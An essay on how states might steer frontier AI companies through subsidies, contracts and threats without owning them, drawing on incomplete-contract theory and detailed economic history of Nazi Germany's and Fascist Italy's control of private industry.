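# Directing frontier AI companies without owning them: subsidies, investment pressure and the fascist precedent

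## What does it mean to direct a company without owning it?

A government can change how a private company behaves without buying it. It can pay the company, place orders with it, attach conditions to its permits or threaten to cut it off. France and Japan steered large parts of their economies this way under elected governments after the Second World War. Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany did so under dictators who kept private property but made it conditional on service to the state. The method is relevant to artificial intelligence because a few private companies build the most capable AI models, and governments want a say in how those companies test, guard and release their models. Whether it could push AI developers toward safety, without the dictatorship that came with it in Italy and Germany, depends first on exactly which powers a state takes over a company it doesn't own.

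### What an owner owns

Ownership includes the rights to keep an asset's profits, to sell it, and to decide how to use it. A state can limit any of these rights separately. A tax takes some of the profit, a rule on foreign buyers narrows the right to sell, and an order to produce one thing before another overrides the owner's choice about how to use the asset.

Decisions about use are the hardest to define, because nobody can list them all in advance. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the economists Grossman and Hart (1986) divided them into specific rights, which a contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. Most important contracts are incomplete, meaning that they cannot specify every action or outcome that matters to the parties. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders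 a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If news then makes a second print run profitable and the contract has no clause about second runs, the owner of the printing press decides whether the run happens.

A government in the publisher's place might order the printer to produce ballot papers before any other job and forbid the sale of the press to a foreigner without official consent. The printer would still hold the title, take the profit, and be able to sell the press to a neighbour. The state would have taken two decisions and left the rest to the printer, including the opening hours, the paper, and whether to buy a second press. This is consistent with Grossman and Hart's definition, under which an owner keeps every right of use that the owner has not given away and that "the government or some other party has not taken by force". Private agreements can impose similar limits.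 For example, a firm that has pledged a machine as collateral may need its lender's permission to sell it.

Unlike the publisher, which has to negotiate if it wants a second run, a government may be able to issue a second order. If it can issue any order at any time, with no court to stop it, the printer decides only what officials have not yet decided. The state then has residual control, whoever legally owns the company. To judge how far a state directs a company, it is therefore more useful to ask who decides matters that no order covers than to count the orders.

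Grossman and Hart also explain why ownership affects how well a company performs. In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can describe, such as the effort of setting up a well-run firm. Later, once the circumstances are clear, they bargain over what to do. Because they can bargain freely at that point, they reach an efficient decision whoever owns the assets. But the owner can refuse, and so gets more of the gains, which each manager anticipates when choosing how much to invest. Giving control to one side therefore strengthens that side's incentive to invest and weakens the other's. So one firm should buy another only when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the other firm's management. The buyer cannot solve this problem by promising to interfere only where it helps, because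 residual rights are by definition the ones nobody could write down beforehand.

Grossman and Hart wrote about two firms, and a state has aims other than profit, but much of the trade-off also applies to a government directing a company. If the government leaves residual control with the company's managers, they keep their incentive to build something valuable, but it has to bargain again whenever it wants something it did not foresee. Unlimited power to give orders would remove the need to bargain, but it may also weaken that incentive and leave the government with a less valuable company to direct.

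### From regulation to nationalisation

The forms of state control run along a scale, according to how many decisions pass to the state.

| Form | Who holds the title | What the state decides | The printer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private owners | Limits that bind every firm of a kind | No printer may use toxic ink |
| Dirigisme | Mostly private owners | The direction of investment and production | Cheap loans go to printers that make schoolbooks |
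| Soft nationalisation | Private owners | A growing share of one company's decisions | Officials approve the customers, then the staff, then the next press |
| Nationalisation | The state | Everything it has not delegated | The state owns the press and appoints the manager |

Dirigisme, from the French *diriger*, to direct, means state direction of investment and production in an economy whose firms are mostly privately owned. French planners after 1945 published plans as guidance and used incentives to draw firms toward them, whereas Soviet planners replaced the profit motive with binding output targets. Nationalisation, strictly, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Soft nationalisation, a newer expression from debates on AI policy, means growing government control over a company through contracts, rules and pressure, without that transfer. Dirigisme and soft nationalisation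 can occur together, since the first describes how a state runs an economy and the second describes what happens to a company over time.

A government can be at several points on this scale at once. France owned its railways and its electricity utility while it used credit and plans to influence private manufacturers. A government can also hold a large block of shares and never use the votes, which gives it profits but little control. It can get control with little profit by holding a golden share, a small stake with special rights such as a veto or a board seat.

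### The fascist formula and the quarrel over it

In Italy, the Grand Council of Fascism, the Fascist Party's highest body, issued a Labour Charter on 21 April 1927. Its seventh article, in the French text of the *Charte du travail* (1927), describes private initiative as the most effective and useful instrument for the nation's interest, and makes those who run a business responsible to the state for the direction of production. The Economist's *Italy's Labour Charter* (1927), by an Italian correspondent, describes a further clause under which the state was to intervene, by inspection, encouragement or direct administration, only where private initiative was lacking or insufficient, or where the public interest of the state required it. Because the state judges its own interest, the last condition sets no real limit on when it can intervene. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the state holds the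 residual rights even though the owner keeps the business.

Fascists elsewhere held much the same view, that private property and private initiative were contingent on service to the state. Hitler wanted each property owner to consider himself "appointed by the state", in a passage that the libertarian writer Sheldon Richman quotes in the fascism entry at Econlib, an economics reference site. Lawrence Dennis, an American fascist, wrote in 1936 that private property and private enterprise have no rights as ends in themselves, according to Econlib's *Similarity between Socialism and Fascism*.

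Historians dispute whether fascism had an economic system of its own. David Baker argued in 2006 that it did, and that fascist states shared its main features: faith in authoritarian planning, corporatist organisation (joint bodies of employers and workers under the state), rejection of both liberal and Marxist materialism, and determination to end class conflict. Stanley Payne, Zeev Sternhell and Robert Paxton (in *The Anatomy of Fascism*, 2004) see similarities between the fascist economies but no distinctive form of organisation. Gerald Feldman and Timothy Mason go further, arguing that the absence of any coherent economic doctrine is what marks fascism, so economic logic cannot explain its leaders' decisions.

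The record of the two regimes favours the sceptics. Paxton finds that they left the distribution of property largely intact and treated economic policy as a means to national unity, expansion and war. Mussolini revalued the lira for prestige, over his finance minister's objections. *Fascism and Capitalism* (Bauerkämper, 2022), a review of the research, describes both dictators' views of the economy as opportunistic. They took from capitalism and socialism whatever served their political goals, and their advertised "third way" between the two remained a myth. Italy implemented even the Labour Charter slowly and only in part, and the corporations, the joint bodies at the centre of the scheme, did not exist until 1934.

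Richman plausibly claims that a state can control what owners do without taking their title. But he goes too far when he describes fascism, at Econlib, as "socialism with a capitalist veneer", in which ministries planned everything and the owners were owners in name only. Bauerkämper reports that the Nazi leadership preserved the property and contractual freedom of firms willing to collaborate, accepted that they would calculate their profits, and relied more on incentives than on coercion. Some coal and steel producers turned down the regime's plans.

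If the sceptics are right, fascist governments directed their economies only with subsidies, orders, permits and threats, which are available to almost any state. Dirigisme is the wider term for steering an economy by such means, and most states that practised it, including postwar France, Japan and India, were not fascist. The fascist states differed in the legal position of everyone in them, including owners. Individual rights, as Paxton puts it, "had no autonomous existence", and the regime could imprison or kill its inhabitants, or seize their property, at will. An industrialist considering refusing an order could not count on the courts for protection. It is far from obvious that the same instruments would work as well on companies that can count on the courts.

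### Frontier labs and safety goals

The companies discussed here are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are primarily AI companies, while Google has many other businesses, which give a government more ways to pressure it but make it harder to take over. Each company's most sensitive asset is its models' weights, the numbers learned in training. They are stored as files, so a thief could copy them and run the models elsewhere.

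A government's agreement with a frontier lab is also an extreme case of an incomplete contract. Neither side knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, so an agreement signed this year will not cover some of next year's most important decisions.

A safety goal is a result the state wants from a lab that the lab might not choose unaided. A government could set several:

- security for model weights strong enough to stop criminals and foreign intelligence services;
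- tests before release, for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend;
- a slower or staged release, or a pause in training more capable models;
- checks on customers, and a refusal to serve some of them;
- containment and monitoring of models at work inside the lab, with a reliable way to shut them down;
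- prompt reports to the government about accidents and new capabilities;
- a fixed share of staff and computing power for safety research.

Some of these goals would cost a lab more than others. A company is harmed if its weights are stolen, so it will pay for a good deal of security without any prompting, though perhaps less than the public would want. It has less reason to delay a release voluntarily, because it would lose revenue while its competitors went ahead.

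### When does a firm comply?

A simple inequality, the participation condition, puts the state's instruments and the firm's costs together. Let S be the value of the support the state offers for compliance. Let p be the chance that the state punishes a refusal, L the loss the punishment would bring, and C the cost of compliance, including ground lost to rivals. A firm that complies ends up with S − C. A firm that refuses loses pL on average. Compliance is at least as good as refusal when S − C ≥ −pL, or

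S + pL ≥ C.

In a hypothetical case, a six-month delay would cost a lab $3 billion. The government offers $1 billion in contracts if the lab agrees, and threatens a ban from federal work that would cost it $4 billion if it refuses. If p is the lab's estimate of the chance that the ban takes effect, the lab complies when 1 + 4p is at least 3, which means p must be at least one half. If its lawyers expect the courts to strike the ban down and p falls to a quarter, the contracts and the avoided risk are together worth only $2 billion, so the lab refuses unless the government doubles the contracts. Within limits, then, a state can make up for weak threats by offering more money.

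It can also lower C, the cost of delay. If $2 billion of that cost comes from losing customers to other domestic labs, an order that binds all of those labs equally reduces C to $1 billion, and the original contracts are then enough without a threat. C would still include the cost of losing customers to foreign labs.

S includes only support that the lab would lose by refusing. A conditional subsidy counts, because a firm receives or keeps it only if it does what the state has specified, but a tax credit that every company gets regardless does not. The values of p and L are the lab's own estimates, so a bluff can work for a while. The inequality also simplifies by treating a company as a single, calculating decision-maker. Founders may refuse a profitable offer on principle, or accept a loss because they share the government's aim. Directors who face a penalty that would destroy the firm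 may give in even when they think the penalty is unlikely.

The inequality also assumes that officials can tell real compliance from superficial compliance. If a lab can satisfy an inspector with a superficial test, it will weigh S + pL against only the cost of that test. So there are two separate questions to answer. Can a state make frontier labs comply, when they are rich, have lawyers and fear their rivals? And if they do comply, does that make their AI any safer?

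## How did Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany steer private industry?

Germany had more elaborate controls than Italy, and they developed piecemeal. Some began as emergency measures in the Depression, before Hitler took office in January 1933, and his government added others as it ran into shortages. By the late 1930s officials had a say in most of what a large company bought, borrowed, earned and built.

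### Rationing materials and money

German factories depended on imported cotton, rubber, oil and ores, and the country was short of foreign currency to pay for them. In 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, head of the central bank and recently appointed economics minister, announced the New Plan, which tightened state control over trade and currency transfers. Bauerkämper describes the oversight agencies that policed it. Importers had to get foreign currency from the state, so the officials who allocated it also decided which factories received cotton or copper. This let the government favour an arms maker over a toy maker without commanding either.

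According to the historian Hayes in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, these trade controls had grown by 1938 into a system that rationed every factor of production, including labour, machinery and building materials. The system became stricter during the war and had almost no gaps from 1942.

In early 1939, while Germany was still at peace, the chemicals company Degussa applied for building permits and construction materials for new metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide plants. It led the German market in both products. The official in charge of the chemical industry had once worked for IG Farben, a competitor and the country's largest company. He refused the applications until 1942, too late for Degussa to finish either factory before the war ended. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben, and its lead in peroxide to state-founded plants and a rival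 with better political connections.

Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms still had ample room to plan their own production and investment, despite the rationing and licensing. Degussa's experience suggests that this freedom was limited, since a company might be free to turn down a project the state wanted but still be unable to build its own.

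Controls on profit had a similar effect. The tax on company profits rose by five percentage points a year, from 20 per cent in 1935 to 55 per cent in 1942. The government also capped dividends and fixed the interest that companies could earn on their reserves. Companies could invest their remaining profits only if officials released the materials. Hayes therefore treats the large reserves that German firms built up in the 1930s as evidence of constraint, and criticises Buchheim and Scherner for implying that firms could spend them freely.

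Companies could not easily avoid this by borrowing. Banks put their deposits into government debt that paid for rearmament, and the private capital market became less important. Companies that wanted to issue bonds or shares had to wait because the treasury's borrowing came first.

The Nazi state also used industry's own organisations. A law of July 1933 allowed the economics minister to force competitors into a cartel, a group that agrees on prices or output, and to forbid new capacity in their trade. A second law, in February 1934, sorted industry into seven main groups. Appointed officials then replaced the elected leaders of the national industrialists' association, so the association, which had lobbied the government on behalf of business, now also passed on the government's wishes to firms.

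Two measures in late 1936 tied these controls more closely to preparation for war. The Four Year Plan, under Hermann Göring, aimed to raise domestic output of synthetic fuel, synthetic rubber, coal and steel. A decree of 26 November froze prices across the economy, and a price commissioner decided what firms could charge for new products. Firms that could not raise their prices could increase profits only by selling more or cutting costs, both of which the government wanted.

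The German state was becoming industry's most important customer. Its demand rose from 13.6 per cent of gross national product in 1932 to 30.5 per cent in 1938. The economist Bel reports in *Against the mainstream* that public spending grew from 6.7 billion marks in the fiscal year 1932/33 to an estimated 18.8 billion in 1936/37, when tax revenue covered only 61 per cent of it.

Orders on this scale also changed who held power inside companies. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of IG Farben and Degussa both tried to cut investment, because new plants were about to exhaust their firms' reserves. Both failed, though no official had to overrule them. Hayes attributes their failure to several division heads who cared more about expanding with state support than about the finances of the whole company.

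### Contracts that shifted the risk

Rationing could keep firms from doing other things, but it could not by itself get them to build the plants the Nazi regime wanted most, which were for synthetic fuel and rubber. Both products cost far more than imports, so a plant would be profitable only while Germany stayed cut off from world trade, and its owner could not know how long that would last. Officials therefore offered several kinds of investment contract, which differed in who would lose money if demand disappeared.

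| Contract | Who paid for the plant | Who lost if demand ended | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned plant run by a private firm | The state | The state | Explosives and poison gas, which had no peacetime market |
| Guaranteed price for up to ten years | The firm, sometimes with a state loan | The state during the guarantee, the firm afterwards | Synthetic fuel and the first large rubber plant |
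| Subsidy or credit guarantee | The firm, with limited help from the state | The firm, apart from the state's limited share | Products with good prospects in peacetime |

The German army kept its state-owned plants in a holding company called Montan, which leased them to private operators. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, Otto Ambros, an IG Farben manager on trial for war crimes, listed two Montan plants among his projects. The plants, at Gendorf and Dyhernfurth, made poison gas. IG Farben would have had little use for them after a war, and leasing meant it did not have to own them.

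Petrol was different because it would always have buyers at some price. IG Farben had spent years learning to make it from coal at its Leuna works, and had lost almost $40 million doing so by 1932. In December 1933 the company and the new government signed what German History in Documents and Images describes as a minimum-price and marketing contract for a fuel that could not otherwise compete. The state guaranteed the price and sales, and in return it capped the profit. Carl Bosch, IG Farben's supervisory chairman, had asked for the help, although he opposed economic planning and self-sufficiency.

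Buchheim and Scherner emphasise that firms could choose among the contracts, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract even in war-related projects. Hayes agrees that the regime preferred inducements, but he thinks a few forced investments and repeated threats of takeover influenced the bargaining. With or without such pressure, a choice of contracts helps a government that knows less than the firm about a product's prospects. A firm that expects good sales will accept a small subsidy so that it can keep the profits, while one that expects a loss will hold out for a guarantee or a state-owned plant. The government then has less need to pay for risks that the firm would have carried anyway.

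### IG Farben's rubber plants

IG Farben's chemists invented Buna S, a synthetic rubber made from butadiene and styrene, in 1929. The price of natural rubber fell from a record 72.5 cents a pound in the 1920s to 3.4 cents by 1932, which made a synthetic substitute harder to sell. When the army became interested in synthetic tyres in 1933, the company increased its research spending but resisted pressure to build a factory.

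The economic historian Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change*, thinks IG Farben was reluctant to invest in synthetic rubber more because it feared committing to one type before a better one appeared than because natural rubber was cheap. He doubts that cheap natural rubber is a sufficient explanation, since the company accepted a similar market risk when it signed the petrol contract. Buna S was also too tough for tyre makers' machines.

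The 1937 contract for the first large plant, at Schkopau, addressed these worries and covered capacity of 24,000 tonnes a year. IG Farben paid for about half of the construction and borrowed the rest from the Reich, the German state. If private tyre makers would not buy the rubber, the Reich would take the whole output. The Reich also guaranteed a minimum price, which the two sides were to reset every six months based on the plant's accounts. If the guaranteed price was 4 marks a kilogram, the Reich paid IG Farben 1 mark per kilogram when the rubber sold for 3, and IG Farben paid the Reich 1 mark per kilogram when it sold for 5.

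Because the price was tied to costs, IG Farben would otherwise have had no reason to economise, so the contract let it keep 10 per cent of whatever it saved through its own measures.

The company's chemists soon found a heat treatment that made Buna S soft enough for tyre production, while currency controls and import duties kept natural rubber out of the German market. With sales now nearly certain, IG Farben gave up the price and sales guarantees in all its later contracts for additional capacity. Ambros put the cost of one of the new plants at more than 100 million marks. In the participation condition, the protected market had reduced C, the cost of complying, so the state could get its rubber with a smaller S.

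Hayes argues that IG Farben also expanded because its managers feared losing their monopoly. Without that fear, he argues, the company would not have built so fast or agreed to put a plant at Auschwitz, where it used concentration camp prisoners as forced labour.

IG Farben still could not set its own price after giving up the guarantees. The price commissioner cut it from 4 marks a kilogram in 1937 to 3 marks in 1938 and 1939, and to 2.30 marks after 1940. Costs at Schkopau also fell, from 2.16 marks a kilogram in 1939 to 1.60 in 1941 and 1.38 in early 1944. At the official price, a plant with those costs would have made 84 pfennigs a kilogram in 1939, 70 in 1941 and 92 in early 1944. By cutting the price, the state took part of the producer's gain from lower costs, which the producer could recover by lowering costs further.

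The United States made the same rubber under different contracts. After Japan's invasion of Southeast Asia cut off natural rubber, American companies would not put their own money into Buna S. The government paid for all 15 plants and leased them to private operators for a dollar a year. It reimbursed the operators' production costs, and they had to share their rubber patents with one another for free.

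American costs per pound fell by about 60 per cent between 1943 and 1949, compared with 36 per cent at Schkopau, largely because the American plants switched to a cheaper raw material. They had started with butadiene made from grain alcohol, which was quick to produce but cost four times as much as butadiene made from oil. Streb calculated that if they had used oil from the start, their costs would have stayed within about 4 per cent of their original level. IG Farben's laboratories had also developed better methods, including a way of making rubber at low temperature, which American firms adopted after the war. Streb blames the patent pool for the slower American progress, since no firm could expect an advantage from an invention that it had to give away.

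The comparison sets a single German plant against an American average, and Streb leaves open how far forced labour reduced German firms' costs, so it is better evidence about incentives than about which programme was better run. The Americans, whose contracts rewarded output, made about 731,000 tonnes of Buna S in 1945, more than six times Germany's best year. Both governments got roughly the behaviour they paid for, and the United States did so without a dictatorship. Both also had the advantage that rubber output is easy to measure.

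### Why the regime sold banks and steel shares

The German state did not build and run more of these factories itself partly because budget law allowed the Reich to take a stake in a business only for an important purpose that it could not achieve better by other means. Ideology was another reason, since Hitler believed that competition selects the strongest and was reluctant to do away with private owners altogether. Buchheim and Scherner add that the regime was convinced private property gave firms an important incentive to become more efficient. The Nazi Party's 1920 programme had demanded the nationalisation of trusts, but the government showed no interest in carrying that out.

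The Nazi government sold companies that earlier governments had rescued. After the banking crash of 1931, the state owned 38.5 per cent of Deutsche Bank, 71 per cent of Commerzbank and 97 per cent of Dresdner Bank. In 1932 it also paid more than three times the market value for shares in a mining company, which gave it control of United Steelworks, the second-largest joint-stock company in Germany. The Nazi government sold the bank shares between 1935 and 1937 for 248 million marks. A reorganisation of United Steelworks reduced the state's stake from a majority to less than a quarter, and the government sold that remaining stake in 1936 for about 100 million marks.

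Bel estimates that all such sales between April 1934 and March 1938 raised at least 595.5 million marks, or 1.37 per cent of the Reich's fiscal revenue. The countries of the European Union raised a similar share, 1.79 per cent, at the height of their privatisations in 1997–2000. The German total could be too low, because the government stopped publishing detailed budgets in 1935 and some sales may be missing. It could also be too high, because the largest item, 224 million marks of railway preference shares, comes from a budget of planned sales. Without that item, the proceeds would be about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

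Nazi Germany was the only Western capitalist country systematically selling state companies at the time. Bel finds two main motives. The government needed money to cover the huge deficit created by rearmament, and it wanted the support of industrialists, most of whom had kept their distance from the party before 1933. He thinks ideology explains little, since the party had campaigned for nationalisation.

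The government gave up little control through the sales. It sold ownership and the right to the profits but kept the decisions it cared about. The Banking Act of December 1934 had already given it strict supervision of private banks, and it put most of its bank shares up for sale only after that. Bel quotes a 1937 report in *The Banker*, a financial magazine, that the government had lost interest in holding bank shares once its control over the banks was complete.

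Bel also describes the transfer of welfare and workplace services to Nazi organisations, such as the German Labour Front, as privatisation. This stretches the term, because these organisations belonged to the ruling party and relied on fees that people could not in practice refuse to pay. The transfer took the spending out of the state budget, but the regime still controlled it.

The Nazi government usually preferred private ownership, but it made exceptions when private owners would not supply something it badly wanted. It nationalised two aircraft makers, Junkers and Arado. When the Ruhr steel companies declined to smelt low-grade German ore, Göring founded a state steelworks, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring.

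### Italy's corporations and its state holding company

Mussolini had been in power for ten years when Hitler took office, and his government had a more ambitious theory of how to organise an economy. Its corporations, finally set up in 1934, were meant to settle disputes between employers and workers in each sector and regulate production in the national interest. They never had a provincial or local administration, so they could hardly inspect factories or enforce a production plan.

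Employers still gained from the arrangement. They kept their property and their freedom to make contracts, and they had little to fear from strikes because the regime had broken up the independent trade unions. Bauerkämper concludes that the corporate system supported capitalism while restricting competition and discouraging innovation.

Licensing gave the Italian state more direct control over investment. From 1933, firms in industries listed by the government needed permission to build or enlarge a plant. Officials can use licences to block factories, but not to get them built. Licensing also keeps out new competitors, so existing companies have good reason to welcome it.

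The Italian government used tariffs and purchase orders to get things built, especially after the League of Nations imposed sanctions over the invasion of Abyssinia in 1935. It supported aviation, synthetic rubber and synthetic textiles, and profits in those industries rose considerably. The companies came to depend on state demand. Because they had few competitors, they also built more capacity than they could use, and their productivity suffered. In Germany, the price commissioner's repeated price cuts had at least made inefficiency costly for IG Farben.

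The largest change in Italian industry came from a government rescue. Italy's big banks owned large shareholdings in manufacturing companies, and the Depression ruined many of those companies, which put the banks at risk too. The government founded the Istituto Mobiliare Italiano (IMI) in 1931 to lend to industry. In 1933 it added the Istituto per la Ricostruzione Industriale (IRI), a state holding company that took over the banks' industrial shares. IRI ran its holdings as businesses and had nothing to do with the regime's corporatist bodies.

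By 1935 IRI controlled companies that accounted for 42 per cent of Italy's joint-stock capital. In 1937 its companies produced 80 per cent of the country's ships, half of its iron and steel and 29 per cent of its electrical industry's output. The 42 per cent includes private investors' shares in IRI-controlled companies and leaves out the many small firms that had no shares to sell. Even so, Bauerkämper finds that public authorities directed more of the economy in Italy than in Germany by the late 1930s.

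Fascist Italy is therefore hard to describe as a state that directed industry without nationalising it, because it came to own shipyards, steelworks and banks, and kept them. The description does fit the Labour Charter's preference for private initiative fairly well, and IRI did not begin as part of a long-term plan for public ownership. The state acquired failing assets rather than confiscating healthy ones, and the businesses it took over kept the legal form of ordinary companies.

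Germany's government had inherited a similar problem from the slump, but it sold its shares once rising prices brought buyers. The precedent for steering industry without owning it is therefore mainly German. Italy's experience is a warning that if a private company the government depends on runs out of money, whether it makes steel or trains AI models, the government may have to either become its owner or let the work stop.

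## Did firms comply for the money or from fear?

Historians disagree about why German industrialists built what the Nazi government wanted. If guarantees, loans and profits were enough to persuade them, an elected government could offer similar terms. If they signed contracts because they feared losing their companies or going to prison, the same contracts would achieve less in a country with independent courts. Few scholars still think the industrialists simply agreed with the policy. *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021) quotes a foreword in which Hayes writes that very few studies find German industrialists and bankers enthusiastic about Nazi economic policy, or even generally accepting of it.

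### Property on condition

Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, gives coercion a large role. He argues that the Nazi and Soviet economies worked in similar ways. Both governments fixed prices, so prices could no longer guide production, and they set quantity targets instead. The Soviet state could give its factories orders because it owned them. The German state did not own most factories, so it signed long-term contracts to buy an industry's output at fixed prices. Temin calls these contracts "decidedly unequal" because the regime regarded private property as conditional on its use and could nationalise whatever its owners were not using for Nazi goals.

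One of his examples is the aircraft maker Junkers. When Professor Junkers refused to do what the government wanted, the state took over his factory and compensated him. Temin dates the takeover to 1934, while Hayes puts the forced sale in 1933. Either way, firms negotiating with the government later in the decade could see what had happened to a company that refused.

Farming fits Temin's argument better than industry does. The regime banned the sale of farmland, and marketing boards with monopoly rights bought quotas of produce at fixed prices. Farmers kept their title but lost the power to decide how to run their farms and the claim to any income left over. Citing Grossman and Hart, Temin concludes that the regime had put farm ownership, meaning discretion over operations, "into escrow".

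Officials had less control over factories. Temin notes that the Four Year Plan was less comprehensive than the Soviet plans, and that a secret 1938 strategy paper described the plan's bureaucracy as inefficient and badly short of staff. That bureaucracy could frighten a few firms but could not run thousands, so it needed managers who had some reason of their own to cooperate. Temin therefore goes too far in concluding that the Nazis were socialist in practice as well as in name.

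### Firms that refused

Buchheim and Scherner found several firms that turned down government contracts, which firms would rarely have dared to do if every contract had carried a threat of nationalisation. In 1937 the coal company de Wendel declined to build a plant to make fuel from coal. In 1939 IG Farben turned down a request from the economics ministry to expand its rayon production. The machine maker Froriep was willing to expand, but refused to invest until the government agreed to give it a cheap loan and extra tax write-offs. The government did not respond by seizing any of these firms.

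Hayes summarises Buchheim and Scherner's argument in order to attack it. In this summary, Buchheim thinks executives never took the regime's sporadic threats of nationalisation seriously, because carrying them out would have done the regime more harm than good. Scherner adds that the government very rarely used this kind of coercion after the Four Year Plan began. Both point out that a firm could also keep making its usual products if it exported them, because the regime wanted the foreign currency.

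The refusals are good evidence that a company could turn down an ordinary project and survive, but weaker evidence that it could do so without consequences. When IG Farben was reluctant to expand its output of synthetic fibres as fast as the regime wanted, five new regional companies, with what Hayes calls quasi-public finance, took on the production targets and competed with it. Exporting was often unattractive too, because the mark was so overvalued and the export subsidies so cumbersome that German firms generally earned more per unit at home.

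### Brabag and the Salzgitter ore

Hayes accepts that the regime seized companies or founded state competitors only for very important projects, after its financial offers had failed. He disagrees with Buchheim and Scherner about how those few cases affected other firms.

Braunkohle-Benzin AG, or Brabag, was founded in 1934 to make petrol from brown coal. Several firms did not want to invest in it, so Schacht, the economics minister, used his powers of decree to make them provide the capital. By contrast, IG Farben had negotiated its own petrol contract the year before.

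The conflict over iron ore was longer and more threatening. Stallbaumer's *Between Coercion and Cooperation* follows it through Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group. German ore was low-grade, and the Ruhr steel companies could buy ore more cheaply from Sweden and Spain. In December 1936 Göring warned that any owner who could not decide to exploit his mines would have to sell them to someone who could. Talks followed, and his officials became convinced that the companies would not cooperate. In July 1937 Göring announced that a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, would mine and process the ore. Firms that had started mining in the Salzgitter district would have to hand over their deposits in exchange for a minority of the new company's shares.

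Ernst Poensgen and Albert Vögler of United Steelworks led the opposition. The state had sold its remaining stake in the company only the year before. They drafted a memorandum against the plan, while Göring followed their discussions through hidden microphones, tapped telephones and an informer. Flick attended the meetings but also had an associate negotiate separately with the Göring works. On 13 August Göring sent Flick a note thanking him for placing himself "in opposition to other leaders" of the steel industry.

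Later that month, when the memorandum was ready, Göring warned the industrialists that their resistance was starting to look like sabotage. Hayes describes this as a blunt signal that Göring would prosecute corporate leaders under the laws against economic sabotage. Flick and several others refused to sign, and the opposition collapsed. Stallbaumer notes that nobody can know what would have happened if the firms had persisted, but she takes the speed of the collapse as a sign that they were intimidated, or at least unwilling to take chances.

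Göring threatened the directors personally as well as their companies, and the participation condition does not distinguish between these threats. A director might risk the company's ore fields but not his own freedom.

### What industrialists wrote in private

After 1938 the regime rarely seized large companies in this way. This could be because its financial offers were good enough, or because firms had become too frightened to refuse them. The number of seizures therefore can't settle the dispute, and private documents from the time are more useful.

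Hayes relies heavily on the minutes of a meeting in Poensgen's office on 20 October 1938. Wilhelm Zangen, who chaired the steel company Mannesmann and headed the national industry organisation, reported on a conversation with Göring, who wanted industry to increase its export earnings by a billion marks in the coming year to pay for materials needed to prepare for war. If it failed, Göring would appoint a state commissioner to direct the economy, with the power to seize any sector that could not meet the state's demands. Whoever took the minutes, probably Poensgen, added that expropriation would be unavoidable if companies gave the state reason to call their performance unsatisfactory, and that business "never has been in such danger as today".

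The minutes are strong evidence that some of the most powerful businessmen in Germany took the threat seriously. Poensgen was writing for a small circle of colleagues, so he had much less reason to exaggerate the pressure he had been under than an industrialist on trial at Nuremberg did.

Göring partly carried out this threat. In 1939 the government appointed Paul Walter as commissar for coal, with authority to dictate output and distribution. Walter was so incompetent that coal producers became keener to work with the regime, if only to avoid more officials like him. The head of the Göring works pushed him aside two years later. Hayes counts this as proof that the threats were real. The episode also gives some support to Buchheim, because it shows how badly direct control could work and because the government did not take over the mines.

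Other companies had similar worries. In 1936 Opel told its American parent, General Motors, that it faced "a veiled threat of confiscation". In the autumn of 1939 the American managers left Opel's board and agreed to make parts for German bombers, in order to prevent a takeover by Junkers. In July 1940 the chairman of Degussa's managing board warned his colleagues that the danger of a state-imposed economic system would grow if private business seemed to be expanding too slowly.

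In *The role of anti-capitalism in Hitler's world view*, Zitelmann (2022) argues that Hitler was sceptical about nationalising everything because he thought it would end natural selection among businesses. From the mid-1930s, however, Hitler grew more convinced that a planned economy was far superior to a market economy. In February 1942, according to the libertarian outlet Mises Wire, he told Goebbels that industrialists who would not follow the government's directives would have to lose their plants, even if that ruined them. Executives could not have known all this, but they would have been unwise to assume that the regime would never act against its own economic interest.

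Even an unlikely threat can change a decision if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a company is worth 500 million marks, and its directors see a 5 per cent chance that the state will confiscate it if they refuse to build a plant. Their expected loss from refusing is 25 million marks, so they would accept a contract on which they expected to lose 20 million. The threat of prison increases the expected loss from refusing, and compensation reduces it. Both Junkers and the Salzgitter owners received some compensation.

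Hayes argues that firms learned from each case, so the regime needed less force each time. It used a decree to fund Brabag in 1934 and a threat of prosecution to get the Salzgitter ore in 1937. In 1941, private firms paid their portion of Kontinentale Öl's capital without either. The company was meant to exploit the oil of conquered Eastern Europe, and the state held shares with extra votes that gave it lasting control. This last case is ambiguous because, as Hayes says, the firms also wanted a share of the business in the occupied territories.

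The German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 45 (Fall 2009)* printed Hayes's lecture, a response by Buchheim and Scherner, and a rejoinder from Hayes. Both sides accept that the regime usually bargained with firms, but they disagree about whether executives had the firms that had lost in mind while bargaining.

### Rivals, permits and ambitious managers

According to Hayes, executives were usually less afraid of nationalisation than of losing markets or specialised knowledge to a more cooperative competitor or a new company with state support. In October 1940 IG Farben executives wrote to their chairman that the firm should join the regime's plan to expand aluminium production in Norway, because otherwise the Göring works might enter the field. They recalled that after the First World War the state had acquired the largest aluminium works and IG Farben had been left with only 20 per cent of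 production.

Degussa had a similar reason for agreeing to make carbon black, a material used in tyres, at Gleiwitz. Its managers expected the product to be profitable in the long run, so they needed little persuasion to make it. But Hayes sees no reason to think they would have accepted the state's choice of site or timetable unless they had believed that refusing would endanger their monopoly.

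Officials could also press a firm without threatening it, by withholding what it needed for its own plans. Besides the sodium and peroxide plants that it could not build in time, Degussa wanted a large Central Works to replace its scattered, outdated factories, and it approved the project in November 1939. The government allowed it to spend its own money but otherwise withheld support, because the works was not vital to the war. Little happened until 1942, when Degussa changed the plans to include more formaldehyde for military use. The formaldehyde unit was the only part Degussa had finished when the Soviet army arrived in March 1945.

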